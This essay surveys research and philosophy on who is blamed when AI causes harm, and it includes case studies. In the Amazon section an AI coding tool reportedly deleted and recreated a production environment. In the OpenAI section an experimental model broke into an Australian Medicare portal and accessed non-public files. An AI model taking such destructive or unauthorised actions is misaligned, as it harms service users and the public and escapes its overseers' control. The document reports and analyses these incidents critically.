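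Half of the packets used humanlike language. For example, these state that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others refer to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants judged six short stories in which someone uses AI and something goes wrong, ranking the user, the "developer or deployer", and the AI system from most to least responsible.

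Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor for the developer's rank was 6.4 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were about six times as likely if humanlike language made no difference as if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. By convention, a factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence. Separate analyses gave factors of 4.9 for language models and 3.6 for recommendation systems. For the AI's rank, the factor was 7.3 with both types of system combined.

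The packets on recommendation systems also differ in who they show acting. In the plain version, "companies use them to strongly influence" what people buy, while in the humanlike version the systems do the influencing. Readers of the plain version still ranked developers about the same as other readers did.

There is stronger evidence against moderate effects than against small ones. The main analysis assumed a typical effect of about a quarter of a rank. When Hou and colleagues assumed an effect half that size, the factors fell to 2.6 for language models and 2.0 for recommendation systems, which they treat as inconclusive.

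The ranking may also be hard to shift with any general text. Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, including one about a leading researcher who left Google to speak about them. Afterwards they thought much worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but their ranking of developers barely changed (a Bayes factor of 3.3 in favour of no change). Perhaps people's views about responsibility are stable. Ranks may also be too crude to show a change, since someone who comes to think worse of all three parties can still rank them in the same order.

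The two studies tested different things, so they don't contradict each other. Petersen and Almor changed the wording of the harmful event, so the grammar could affect who seemed to have done it. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of background reading, then gave everyone the same stories about other systems. Those stories often made the AI the grammatical agent too. In one, a restaurant's chatbot "gives incorrect information" to a customer.

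The company was also less visible in the stories used by Hou and colleagues. Dr. A.I. had a named maker that was about to face a lawsuit, whereas participants in the larger study ranked an unnamed "developer or deployer". Because that option combined the two, the study could not detect blame moving from the restaurant to the firm that built its chatbot. The larger study gives fairly good evidence that reading humanlike descriptions in a single session does not change how people later rank the parties. It is still unclear whether the verbs in a news report change blame for the event it describes, since the only evidence comes from the small student sample.

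### When people learn how a system decided

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) provides evidence about the company's decisions from three experiments with 1,153 participants. In the first, a technology firm uses an AI system to hire programmers, and the system rejects a female applicant. Depending on the condition, the system gives no reason, explains that she lacks experience, or explains that it rejected her because she is a woman.

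In the other two, a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients are urgent. The system classifies Taylor as non-critical, in some versions because of gender or race. Taylor then either receives medication or dies without proper care. Participants rated blame from 0 to 6 for the AI, its developer, and the firm or hospital that deployed it, which Lima and colleagues call the "user".

The table shows how much of the variation in blame each factor accounted for, measured by partial eta squared. The explanation column compares all three kinds (none, ordinary and discriminatory).

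| Party | Study 1, explanation | Study 2, explanation | Study 3, explanation | Study 2, patient's death | Study 3, patient's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.02 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Deployer | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Participants blamed the developer more when the system gave a discriminatory reason, and blamed the deployer more when the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that this reflects what each party controls. A developer can decide what the system considers and how it explains itself, while a hospital decides where to use it and so how much harm a bad decision can do.

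When the researchers combined the three studies, an ordinary explanation did not change how much blame anyone received. This counts against the hope that explainable AI will by itself help people hold its makers responsible. Blame depended on whether the explanation revealed something wrong. This fits the bank-hacking experiment, in which people heavily blamed the negligent developer.

But the experiment can't fully separate the visibility of the developer's choices from the injustice they caused. Participants who read that the system had rejected Taylor for being a woman learned something about how it worked and that the decision was unfair. Those who read no explanation could not know either. Outside the laboratory, people often lack this information too. As Lima and colleagues note, most real systems found to discriminate by gender did so indirectly, without considering gender itself.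 An applicant rejected without explanation may have no reason to think about the developer.

### Mentioning the humans behind the AI

Lima and colleagues also asked participants to explain in their own words how much they had blamed the AI. About 40 per cent mentioned the developer or deployer. If thinking about the humans behind a system makes people blame those humans, these participants should have given them higher blame ratings.

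The evidence for this is mixed. In Study 1, participants who mentioned humans blamed the developer and deployer no more than others did. In Study 2 they blamed both more, and in Study 3 they blamed only the deployer more. These differences accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in blame. In all three studies, however, participants who mentioned humans blamed the AI less.

The researchers identified these participants by searching their answers for fragments such as "dev", "progr", "company" and "hospital". This search would also count someone who wrote that the hospital had done nothing wrong. Participants explained their answers after assigning blame, so some may have mentioned the company because they already blamed it. A study could test whether thinking about the company changes how much people blame it by asking a random half of participants to say who built the system before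 they rate anyone.

A later analysis of 993 participants is more informative. Two of the researchers read and sorted the answers themselves, and the analysis estimates how each kind of reason relates to blame while holding the others constant.

| What the participant stressed | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans programmed the system | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 (not significant) |
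| Humans should oversee its use | +0.10 (not significant) | −0.36 | +0.45 |
| The machine decided or is to blame | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 (not significant) |

People blamed the developer more when they thought about programming and the deployer more when they thought about oversight. "The company" is therefore too broad a category, since an account that emphasizes a hospital's lack of supervision may make people blame the hospital more and the developer less.

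People who blamed the machine also blamed its developer slightly more. As with the factory robot, separate ratings show no sign that blaming the AI protects the company from blame. Lima and colleagues suggest that some participants may treat the system and its developer as one, or hold the developer responsible for the system as they would a supervisor for a subordinate.

### Companies that are hard to tell apart

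In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and killed six people. The shipping company Maersk had leased the ship, Synergy Marine operated it and Grace Ocean owned it. *Ambiguous Actorhood* (Knight and Goldstein, 2026) uses the crash to illustrate how a firm can seem like a single actor in its advertising but like several when something goes wrong. Similarly, one company may train an AI model, another may build a product on it and a third may use that product with its customers.

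Knight and Goldstein tested the effect of corporate structure in a preregistered experiment with 802 American adults. It did not involve AI. Participants read a short news article about Fincorp, a financial company involved in tax evasion through overseas tax havens. In one version, Fincorp acts as a single company. In another, one of its subsidiaries is directly responsible for the evasion. In the third, the evasion is the responsibility of a joint venture that has a complicated structure and includes Fincorp.

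| Structure | Blame for Fincorp (1–5) | Fincorp's control and planning (1–7) | Difficulty of telling who was responsible (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single company | 4.62 | 6.48 | 2.18 |
| Subsidiary | 4.22 | 5.82 | 3.04 |
| Joint venture | 3.94 | 5.53 | 3.59 |

People blamed Fincorp about 9 per cent less in the version with a subsidiary, and 15 per cent less in the version with a joint venture, than in the version with a single company. The paper reports these differences as 9.5 and 17.3 per cent because it divides each one by the lower score. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce, but people still blamed Fincorp heavily in every version.

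The US tax authority was investigating Fincorp itself in some versions and the subsidiary or joint venture in others. The effect persisted even when Fincorp was under investigation. In those versions, participants gave Fincorp a blame score of 4.27 when it had a subsidiary and 4.09 when it was in a joint venture, both significantly below the 4.62 for the single company.

Knight and Goldstein argue that fragmentation reduces blame overall instead of moving it to other companies. Their support for this is that the other companies also received less than 4.62, with 4.31 for the subsidiary in the second version and 3.94 and 3.80 for the two other entities in the third. But these companies did not exist in the story about a single company, so their blame had no earlier level to fall from. The average per company fell, while the total rose. Counting a rating of 1 as no blame, the totals are:

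single company: 4.62 − 1 = 3.6

with a subsidiary: (4.22 − 1) + (4.31 − 1) = 6.5

with a joint venture: (3.94 − 1) + (3.94 − 1) + (3.80 − 1) = 8.7

It is unclear whether the average or the total better measures blame "overall". The response format would make a large difference for Fincorp. Its own rating fell by at most 15 per cent, but if participants had divided 100 per cent of the blame in proportion to these ratings, its share would have dropped from 100 per cent to 49 and then to 34.

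Fincorp's rating may have fallen because participants judged that it had done less, not because the structure confused them. Fincorp carries out the evasion itself in one version, while another entity is directly responsible in the others. Participants did find it harder to tell who was responsible as the structure grew more complex, but even in the joint venture they did not, on average, find it difficult (3.59, below the midpoint of 4). They also rated the same tax evasion as slightly less serious in that version, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 4.11, which may have lowered blame too. A better test would keep the same people at Fincorp making the same decision and vary only the number of company names between them and the crime.

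Earlier research also suggests that distance alone does little to protect a company from blame. Knight and Goldstein report that several studies found that the public tends to blame well-known buyers for what their suppliers do, and that politicians do not escape blame for poor services by contracting them out. Those studies mostly involved two organisations with a clear relationship, so an insurer may avoid little blame by buying a forecasting tool from one developer, but could avoid more by working through many subsidiaries and partners. Knight and Goldstein also acknowledge that people may be more determined to find a culprit when the victim is a patient than when the harm is lost tax revenue.

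### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Companies can influence all three parts of their visibility when they explain a failure. In mid-December 2025, an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, led to two competing accounts. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro can act on its own for its users, and it reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

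In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the same mistake could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A senior AWS employee had told the newspaper that there were at least two outages and that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*.

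The claims about a second outage contradict each other, but the two accounts of the December event could both be largely true. For an AI tool to delete a system, someone must have given it enough access, and someone or something must then misuse that access. The newspaper's sources emphasised the tool's choice, while Amazon emphasised the permission that made it possible. A company spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

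"User error" has an unusual meaning here because Amazon developed and deployed the tool and also employed the user. The phrase keeps the fault inside the company but moves it from the product to whoever set the permissions, and it draws attention away from management's decisions. The company had set a target of 80 per cent weekly use for the tool and was tracking how many staff adopted it, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Decoder reports that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that AWS did not require a second person to review their changes until after the incidents.

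Amazon's statement does not mention the target, but it lists the review among several safeguards the company added afterwards. In the Path Model, the added review is relevant to whether the company could have prevented the outage, because a firm that can require a review in January could probably have required one in December. The review does not establish whether the firm had a duty to require one before anything went wrong.

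The case also suggests that companies won't always use AI as a scapegoat. Stanford's leaders blamed an algorithm for their vaccine list, but Stanford wasn't selling the algorithm. Amazon sells subscriptions to Kiro, and customers who blamed the tool might not buy it, whereas a configuration mistake reflects badly mainly on the person who made it. Whether a company blames an AI may therefore depend on whether it earns money from it.

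### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI had no customer or outside user to blame for its breach of Australian government websites. On 18 June 2026, one of its experimental models got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the *Guardian* and others, the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without a private account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files.

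OpenAI published its own account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. It wrote that during internal training and evaluation, "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they ...", said it should have handled its response better, and apologised. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, used almost the same sentence before a parliamentary committee, but said "not directed to" instead of "not authorised to" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). He added that the access should not have happened.

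The one-word change matters for blame because "not authorised" is an admission that the models did something they weren't allowed to do, while "not directed" is a denial that anyone at OpenAI told them to do it. Someone who accepts the denial will treat the breach as unintentional on the company's part, and then ask whether OpenAI had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. Both answers depend on decisions that neither sentence describes, such as what task the company gave the models, what internet access it allowed them and who was monitoring them.

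Both sentences describe the models as acting, as does the version of the Dr. A.I. story that supposedly protects the company. But "our models" identifies the owner, and "internal training and evaluation" places the event within OpenAI's own work. The company's name was equally prominent in the government's account. The two sides differed more in their choice of verb. OpenAI wrote that its models "accessed" the sites, while news reports of the government's announcement used "hacked".

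Much of the criticism concerned what people at OpenAI did after the breach. The company found the activity in mid-August and told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI replied that it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once it finished its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. At the October hearing, it conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

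The government was also slow to respond. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Services Australia alerted the country's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, four days later, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays in Canberra. These delays could not have caused the June breach, but they give critics a reason to blame Services Australia for part of what followed.

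## The argument that some AI harms leave no one responsible

In the disputes over the Kiro outage and the Medicare portal, people disagreed about whom to blame, but both sides assumed that someone was at fault. Some philosophers think this assumption can be wrong when AI systems cause harm. They call such a case a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

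### A lost rover and a war crime

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, whose paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts with ordinary products. Instructions for use, even unwritten ones, transfer control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is therefore responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. With a machine that learns, nobody can write instructions for behaviour it has yet to learn.

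Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what the ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, then uses them to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can argue that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover relied on experience it gained after landing. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

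Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that there is nobody to try in the pilot's place. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but not if the weapon learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them then would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle but did not choose its target, and the machine cannot be held responsible because nobody can punish it.

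Together, the two papers suggest an argument with four premises:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Developers and users lack this control and foresight over some of the harm that learning systems do.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. The harm nonetheless calls for someone to be responsible.

Matthias and Sparrow defend the second premise differently. Matthias argues mainly that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Sparrow thinks unpredictability is not enough to clear an officer of responsibility, because an officer who orders artillery fire also accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. In his view, the officer's responsibility fades only as weapons come to choose their own targets. His argument is therefore about future weapons, and he concludes that armies should not use them.

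### Control at an earlier time

People can be responsible for a harm even if they had no control when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but chose to drink and could foresee the danger. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, contrasts this driver with one whose drink someone secretly drugged. Both lose control of the car, but only the drunk driver is to blame, because that driver's responsibility traces back to an earlier choice.

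Tracing weakens the excuse Matthias gives to programmers. Nobody could have steered the rover away from the hole, but people decided how it would learn, how thoroughly to test it and when to let it drive. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous machine without proper warnings, but says this is different from responsibility for what the machine does. The two are hard to separate, as with the drunk driver, whom most people blame for the death as well as for the drinking.

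Even so, tracing does not establish fault when the earlier decision was reasonable. The driver whose drink was drugged made earlier choices, such as going to the restaurant, but these carried no foreseeable risk of a crash. A developer whose decision to release a system was equally reasonable would have the same excuse.

Philosophers also disagree about how much control a person needs to be responsible. Khomkhunsorn borrows a distinction from the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which can be partial or indirect. Khomkhunsorn argues that Matthias's conclusion depends on requiring strong control, and that weak control is enough for responsibility. Requiring strong control would excuse too many people, including a manager who never directly controls what employees do. But requiring only weak control may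 hold too many people responsible, since even parents have partial, indirect influence over their grown children. A developer differs from a parent in relevant ways, because it chooses what its product is for, can test the product before anyone uses it, and can often withdraw or change it afterwards.

Someone could also fill a gap by willingly taking responsibility. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. David Enoch argues that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can, and should, make himself responsible by an act of will. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), recalls applying this idea to autonomous weapons in earlier work. On this view, an officer could declare responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would partly answer Sparrow's worry about fairness, since nobody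 would force the responsibility on the officer.

Critics reply that people cannot create responsibility just by announcing it. The proposal also depends on volunteers, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason not to volunteer. An officer who takes responsibility may owe the victims' families an explanation and some form of repair, but the declaration cannot make a reasonable decision blameworthy, so there is still no one at fault for the harm.

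### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Matthias also describes lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. One leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could have predicted that lifts which learn by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting far too long, though it could not have predicted that particular wait. Matthias himself stresses that such machines have to make mistakes to improve.

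The difference between foreseeing a type of failure and foreseeing a particular one is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a program that reads chest scans misses a tumour in one of every 10,000 scans, and hospitals use it on 50,000 patients, one scan each:

expected number of missed tumours = 50,000 / 10,000 = 5

probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent

A developer that knows the error rate can be almost certain that the program will fail some patients, even without knowing which ones.

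Matthias argues in a footnote that this kind of foresight does not help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, that does not guarantee against errors. But people don't usually need certainty about the outcome before they blame someone for taking a risk. For example, a haulage firm that ignores worn brakes cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which pedestrian its lorry would hit.

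One of Matthias's own cases also counts against his argument. Programmers build a system to diagnose lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. They set it to report cancer when the result is uncertain, because a missed tumour is more dangerous than a false alarm, so they know that some healthy patients will receive a frightening and expensive wrong diagnosis. Matthias excuses the programmers because they made the best choice available. That may be a good excuse, but it does not depend on their being unable to foresee the harm.

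Whether a failure was foreseeable also depends on how broadly one describes it. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, then injures a small child while running around a flat. Its designers may not have foreseen the galloping, but they could have foreseen that a moving robot might run into a child. "Something might go wrong" is too broad a description, because it makes every accident foreseeable. A reasonable test is whether designers who expected that type of failure would have known what precaution to take. If they expect collisions, they can limit the robot's speed near people, whatever causes it to run, but if they expect only unspecified trouble, they can do little beyond monitoring the robot and making it easy to switch off.

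The second premise is therefore most plausible for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect. It is also more plausible for machines that keep learning in use than for those that stop learning before release, because developers can test the latter in the same form that customers will use. But even a machine that has stopped learning can encounter situations that no tester imagined.

Better foresight does not directly answer Sparrow, because his argument depends on the weapon choosing for itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that arguments like his are based on an incoherent picture of such weapons. His argument does require a narrow middle case, in which the weapon decides enough for itself to relieve the officer of responsibility but not enough to be responsible itself.

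Sparrow defends this middle position by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they don't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to be fully responsible. The comparison shows that the middle position is possible, but it does little to excuse the officer. Most people would blame a commander more for sending children to fight, because the commander knowingly armed people who could not be trusted with weapons. Sparrow could reply that this makes the commander guilty of using child soldiers, not of each killing the children commit. But tracing applies here too, since the risk of such killings is what makes arming children reckless.

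### Whether a machine or a company can be responsible

Sparrow excludes the machine because he thinks responsible agents must be open to punishment, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. An army could stop a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment if the robot felt nothing. The robot's suffering would have to matter enough that people who punished it by mistake would feel they owed it compensation. Sparrow adds that an army would gain little from such a robot, because its destruction would be as serious as a soldier's death.

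*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies there is a responsibility gap, agrees that present AI cannot be responsible, because praise and blame do not affect it. The chapter is more open to the possibility that future AI could be. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do the same job. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea that a machine could feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough for responsibility, since dogs feel pain and people don't hold them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

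Others have proposed holding machines responsible in a more limited sense. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) suggested five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility, and thought that Bernd Stahl's concept of "quasi-responsibility" might also deal with the gap. Under Stahl's concept, society can treat a computer as responsible when this is useful, without claiming that it is a moral agent. Such a label does not make the computer blameworthy, though, and a computer that owns nothing cannot compensate a victim.

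The four premises also leave out the company. Some philosophers regard a company as an agent because it gathers information, weighs reasons and acts through procedures that no single member controls. Its decision can differ from what most of its decision-makers want. Suppose a company's policy is to release a product only if the tests were thorough and the remaining risk is acceptable, and three managers vote on each question separately.

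| Manager | Were the tests thorough? | Is the risk acceptable? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company releases the product because a majority answered yes to each question, although two of the three managers think it should not. If the product hurts someone, Ana and Ben can each truthfully say they thought the release was a mistake. The company still made the decision and can be at fault for it.

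Sparrow's view of punishment fits companies badly, because a company can suffer only in the sense that its members can. If responsible agents must be able to suffer, companies are not responsible for fraud or pollution either, which few people would accept. If suffering is not required, Sparrow needs another reason to exclude machines. He could say that a company, unlike the aircraft in his example, can understand an accusation, give its reasons and change its conduct, because its members can. This reason does not exclude recent AI systems as easily, since they can discuss their conduct at length, though they may not understand the accusation.

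Holding companies responsible helps most when the relevant knowledge and decisions are spread among many employees. Philosophers call this situation the problem of many hands. The handbook chapter illustrates it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made matters worse. According to the chapter, several people were responsible, and the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what. The nH Predict case may be similar, since someone may be responsible even if we don't know who decided the claims.

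Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, are less confident. They argue that bureaucracies and companies can create genuine gaps in blame even without AI. And if no engineer or manager could have predicted a failure, and no test could have revealed it, the company could not have foreseen it either.

The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". This differs from the problem he described in 2004, because a company that ignores the rules can be fully responsible and still escape the consequences.

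### Harms that are nobody's fault

A harm that nobody is responsible for leaves a gap only if somebody should be responsible. Matthias accepts that some losses are accidents. In an earlier version of his Mars example, a technician on Earth steers the rover by remote control, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a sandstorm. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society shares the cost. He gives no clear reason why losing a rover that steers itself should be morally different, apart from his warning that society increasingly depends on such machines.

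Khomkhunsorn, drawing on Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, describes a blameless harm as one that the agent did not intend, did not cause through negligence or recklessness, and could not control. For example, an attentive driver keeping to the speed limit might hit and kill a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. The death is terrible, but it would be a mistake to insist that someone must be to blame.

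Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller extend this reasoning to AI. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept this. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller would accept blameless AI failures if developers reduced the risk as far as technology allows, both in total and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what needs proving. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but people still disagree about what reasonable care for AI would be.

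Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to a weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills. He argues that using it would treat enemies "like vermin", because an army owes even its enemies someone who can answer for their deaths, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. This is a strong reason not to use such a weapon. But if deploying it is wrong because nobody will answer for its killings, then whoever knowingly deploys it is to blame for doing so. Sparrow would have to argue that this person is not also to blame for the deaths that made the deployment wrong.

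Still, harm by an AI system can feel more like something an agent did than like a bridge collapsing. People may want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it, a mismatch that John Danaher calls a "retribution gap".

### Three developers of the same system

How well the argument works depends on what the developer did before the harm. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, independently build the same scan-reading program. As described above, it misses one tumour in 10,000 scans, and it does so only when an old scar lies beside the tumour. Each company's program misses a tumour in a patient who then dies.

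- Alder tested its program on 5,000 scans, saw it miss a tumour beside a scar, and released it without telling anyone.
- Birch ran no test.
- Cedar also tested its program on 5,000 scans, as many as good practice required, and saw no misses. It warned hospitals that rare misses were still possible and checked for them after release.

Alder and Cedar could get different results from the same program by chance:

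probability of no misses in 5,000 scans = (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61 per cent

The argument doesn't excuse Alder. The company was reckless because it controlled the release and knew what type of tumour the program could miss. It can't defend itself by saying that the program learned from data or that nobody could tell which patient would die.

Birch did not know about the flaw only because it had decided not to look. A test like Cedar's had just a 39 per cent chance of revealing the problem, so the patient would probably have died anyway. This might reduce Birch's blame for the death, but Birch was still negligent, and even Sparrow allows that negligent programmers are responsible. *In the loop, out of sync* reports Köhler and colleagues' argument that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. The developers whom participants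 blamed heavily in the bank-hacking experiment resembled Alder or Birch.

Cedar is the difficult case. It controlled the release, but not what the program did with each scan. It also knew that its test could not rule out every error. The highest error rate compatible with a clean test, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that solves:

(1 − p)^5,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0006

This is about 6 misses in every 10,000 scans, or 30 among 50,000 patients. Cedar could therefore foresee that the program might miss tumours, but not that scars would be the cause.

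If responsibility requires full control and knowledge of the particular failure, Cedar is not responsible. But by that standard, neither is a surgeon who operates carelessly without knowing exactly what will go wrong. If partial control and foresight of the type of failure are enough, Cedar meets both conditions. It is still not to blame, because it acted well, provided that the program finds enough tumours that doctors would miss to justify the risk. Since Cedar is not to blame under either standard, whether its patient's death leaves a responsibility gap depends on the fourth premise, that such a death calls for someone to be responsible.

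In practice, it may be hard to tell Birch from Cedar. A company might test its program on 500 scans, or on 5,000 scans from a single hospital, and say that it took care. Without an agreed standard, people could disagree about whether the company was negligent even if they knew everything it had done.

### What a careful developer still owes

Kiener would say that Cedar is responsible although it did nothing wrong. He means that Cedar is answerable, or obliged to explain and justify its conduct to those it has harmed. In his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. They need not have been at fault. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability".

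Kiener's main example is Williams's lorry driver, who hit and killed a child. It would be callous for the driver to tell the child's parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains why using the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something does not disappear when a person fails to do it. Someone who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting people. He can no longer save the child, so the next best thing includes explaining what happened, acknowledging his part in it and showing that he took the death seriously.

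Many people could be answerable for an AI system in this way, including its engineers, testers, safety consultants and users, and the officials who checked that it met the rules. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He adopts Michael Zimmerman's view that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, so involving more people doesn't make each one less responsible. In this respect, his view suits separate ratings of each party's blame better than a measure that divides blame among them.

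An abundance of responsible people also causes a problem, because victims cannot realistically demand an answer from everyone, and choosing a few people to answer would be arbitrary and unfair. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer to take responsibility. The volunteer would already be answerable, so taking responsibility would no longer mean creating it from nothing. It would give others permission to hold that person to account without treating them unfairly.

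One could reply that people can answer for a death without being to blame for it, so a gap in blame remains. Kiener accepts that blame may be right when an investigation finds fault. When it finds none, he asks why anyone would still need blame once victims could get answers from those involved. This moves the argument to the fourth premise. For Cedar, his view is persuasive, because the patient's family has a strong claim to an explanation but only a weak claim to have someone blamed. But he does not show, or try to show, that someone is to blame for every harm.

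Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which can occur separately. The table gives hypothetical examples about software that forecasts how long patients need care.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Everyone involved in a wrongful denial has a legitimate excuse |
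| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor cannot tell a family why the software predicted 19 days |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain their decisions to the public | A public agency uses software whose private owner keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers improve the forecasts, but nobody thinks it is their job to check for wrongful denials |

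Matthias and Sparrow deal mainly with culpability, but the other gaps can arise even when someone is clearly to blame. Alder's managers deserve blame for releasing the program, but their engineers might still be unable to explain why it missed a tumour. This seems to be a problem for Kiener's proposal, because people cannot give an answer they do not have. He replies that the answer need not be technical, since an engineer who did everything right can say so and explain what precautions the team took. That may be enough for the lorry driver, but a family whose relative died because of a program's recommendation could reasonably want to know why the program made it.

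Daniel Tigard rejects the gap more directly. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he opposes both the pessimists who would restrict or halt AI because of the gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it. Both assume that technology has created a gap, whereas Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. People do have other responses to harm besides finding and punishing a culprit. But flexible responses are not necessarily fair, and Matthias worried about unfairness to people who lacked control.

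Himmelreich and Köhler see disagreements like this as partly about which concept of responsibility to adopt. Whether Cedar is responsible depends on whether "responsible" implies strong control, weak control or only a duty to answer, and more facts about the program won't settle that. They propose choosing between these concepts by asking what people need responsibility for. One purpose is to give people what they deserve, which counts against blaming Cedar. Another is to encourage care, which may favour making even careful developers answer for failures, so that they keep looking for flaws. Critics could object that this removes the gap only by redefining responsibility. The proposal meets that objection only if the new concept serves the important purposes at least as well as the old one. A concept that closed every gap by blaming whoever was closest to the harm would fail, because it would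 punish people who didn't deserve it.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), trace the dispute to an older disagreement. Some philosophers think that whether a person is responsible is independent of our practices of blame, and that blame is appropriate only if the person had the necessary control and knowledge. Others, following Peter Strawson, think that our practices of holding one another responsible, through reactions such as resentment, determine what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held the second view and believed in a responsibility gap.

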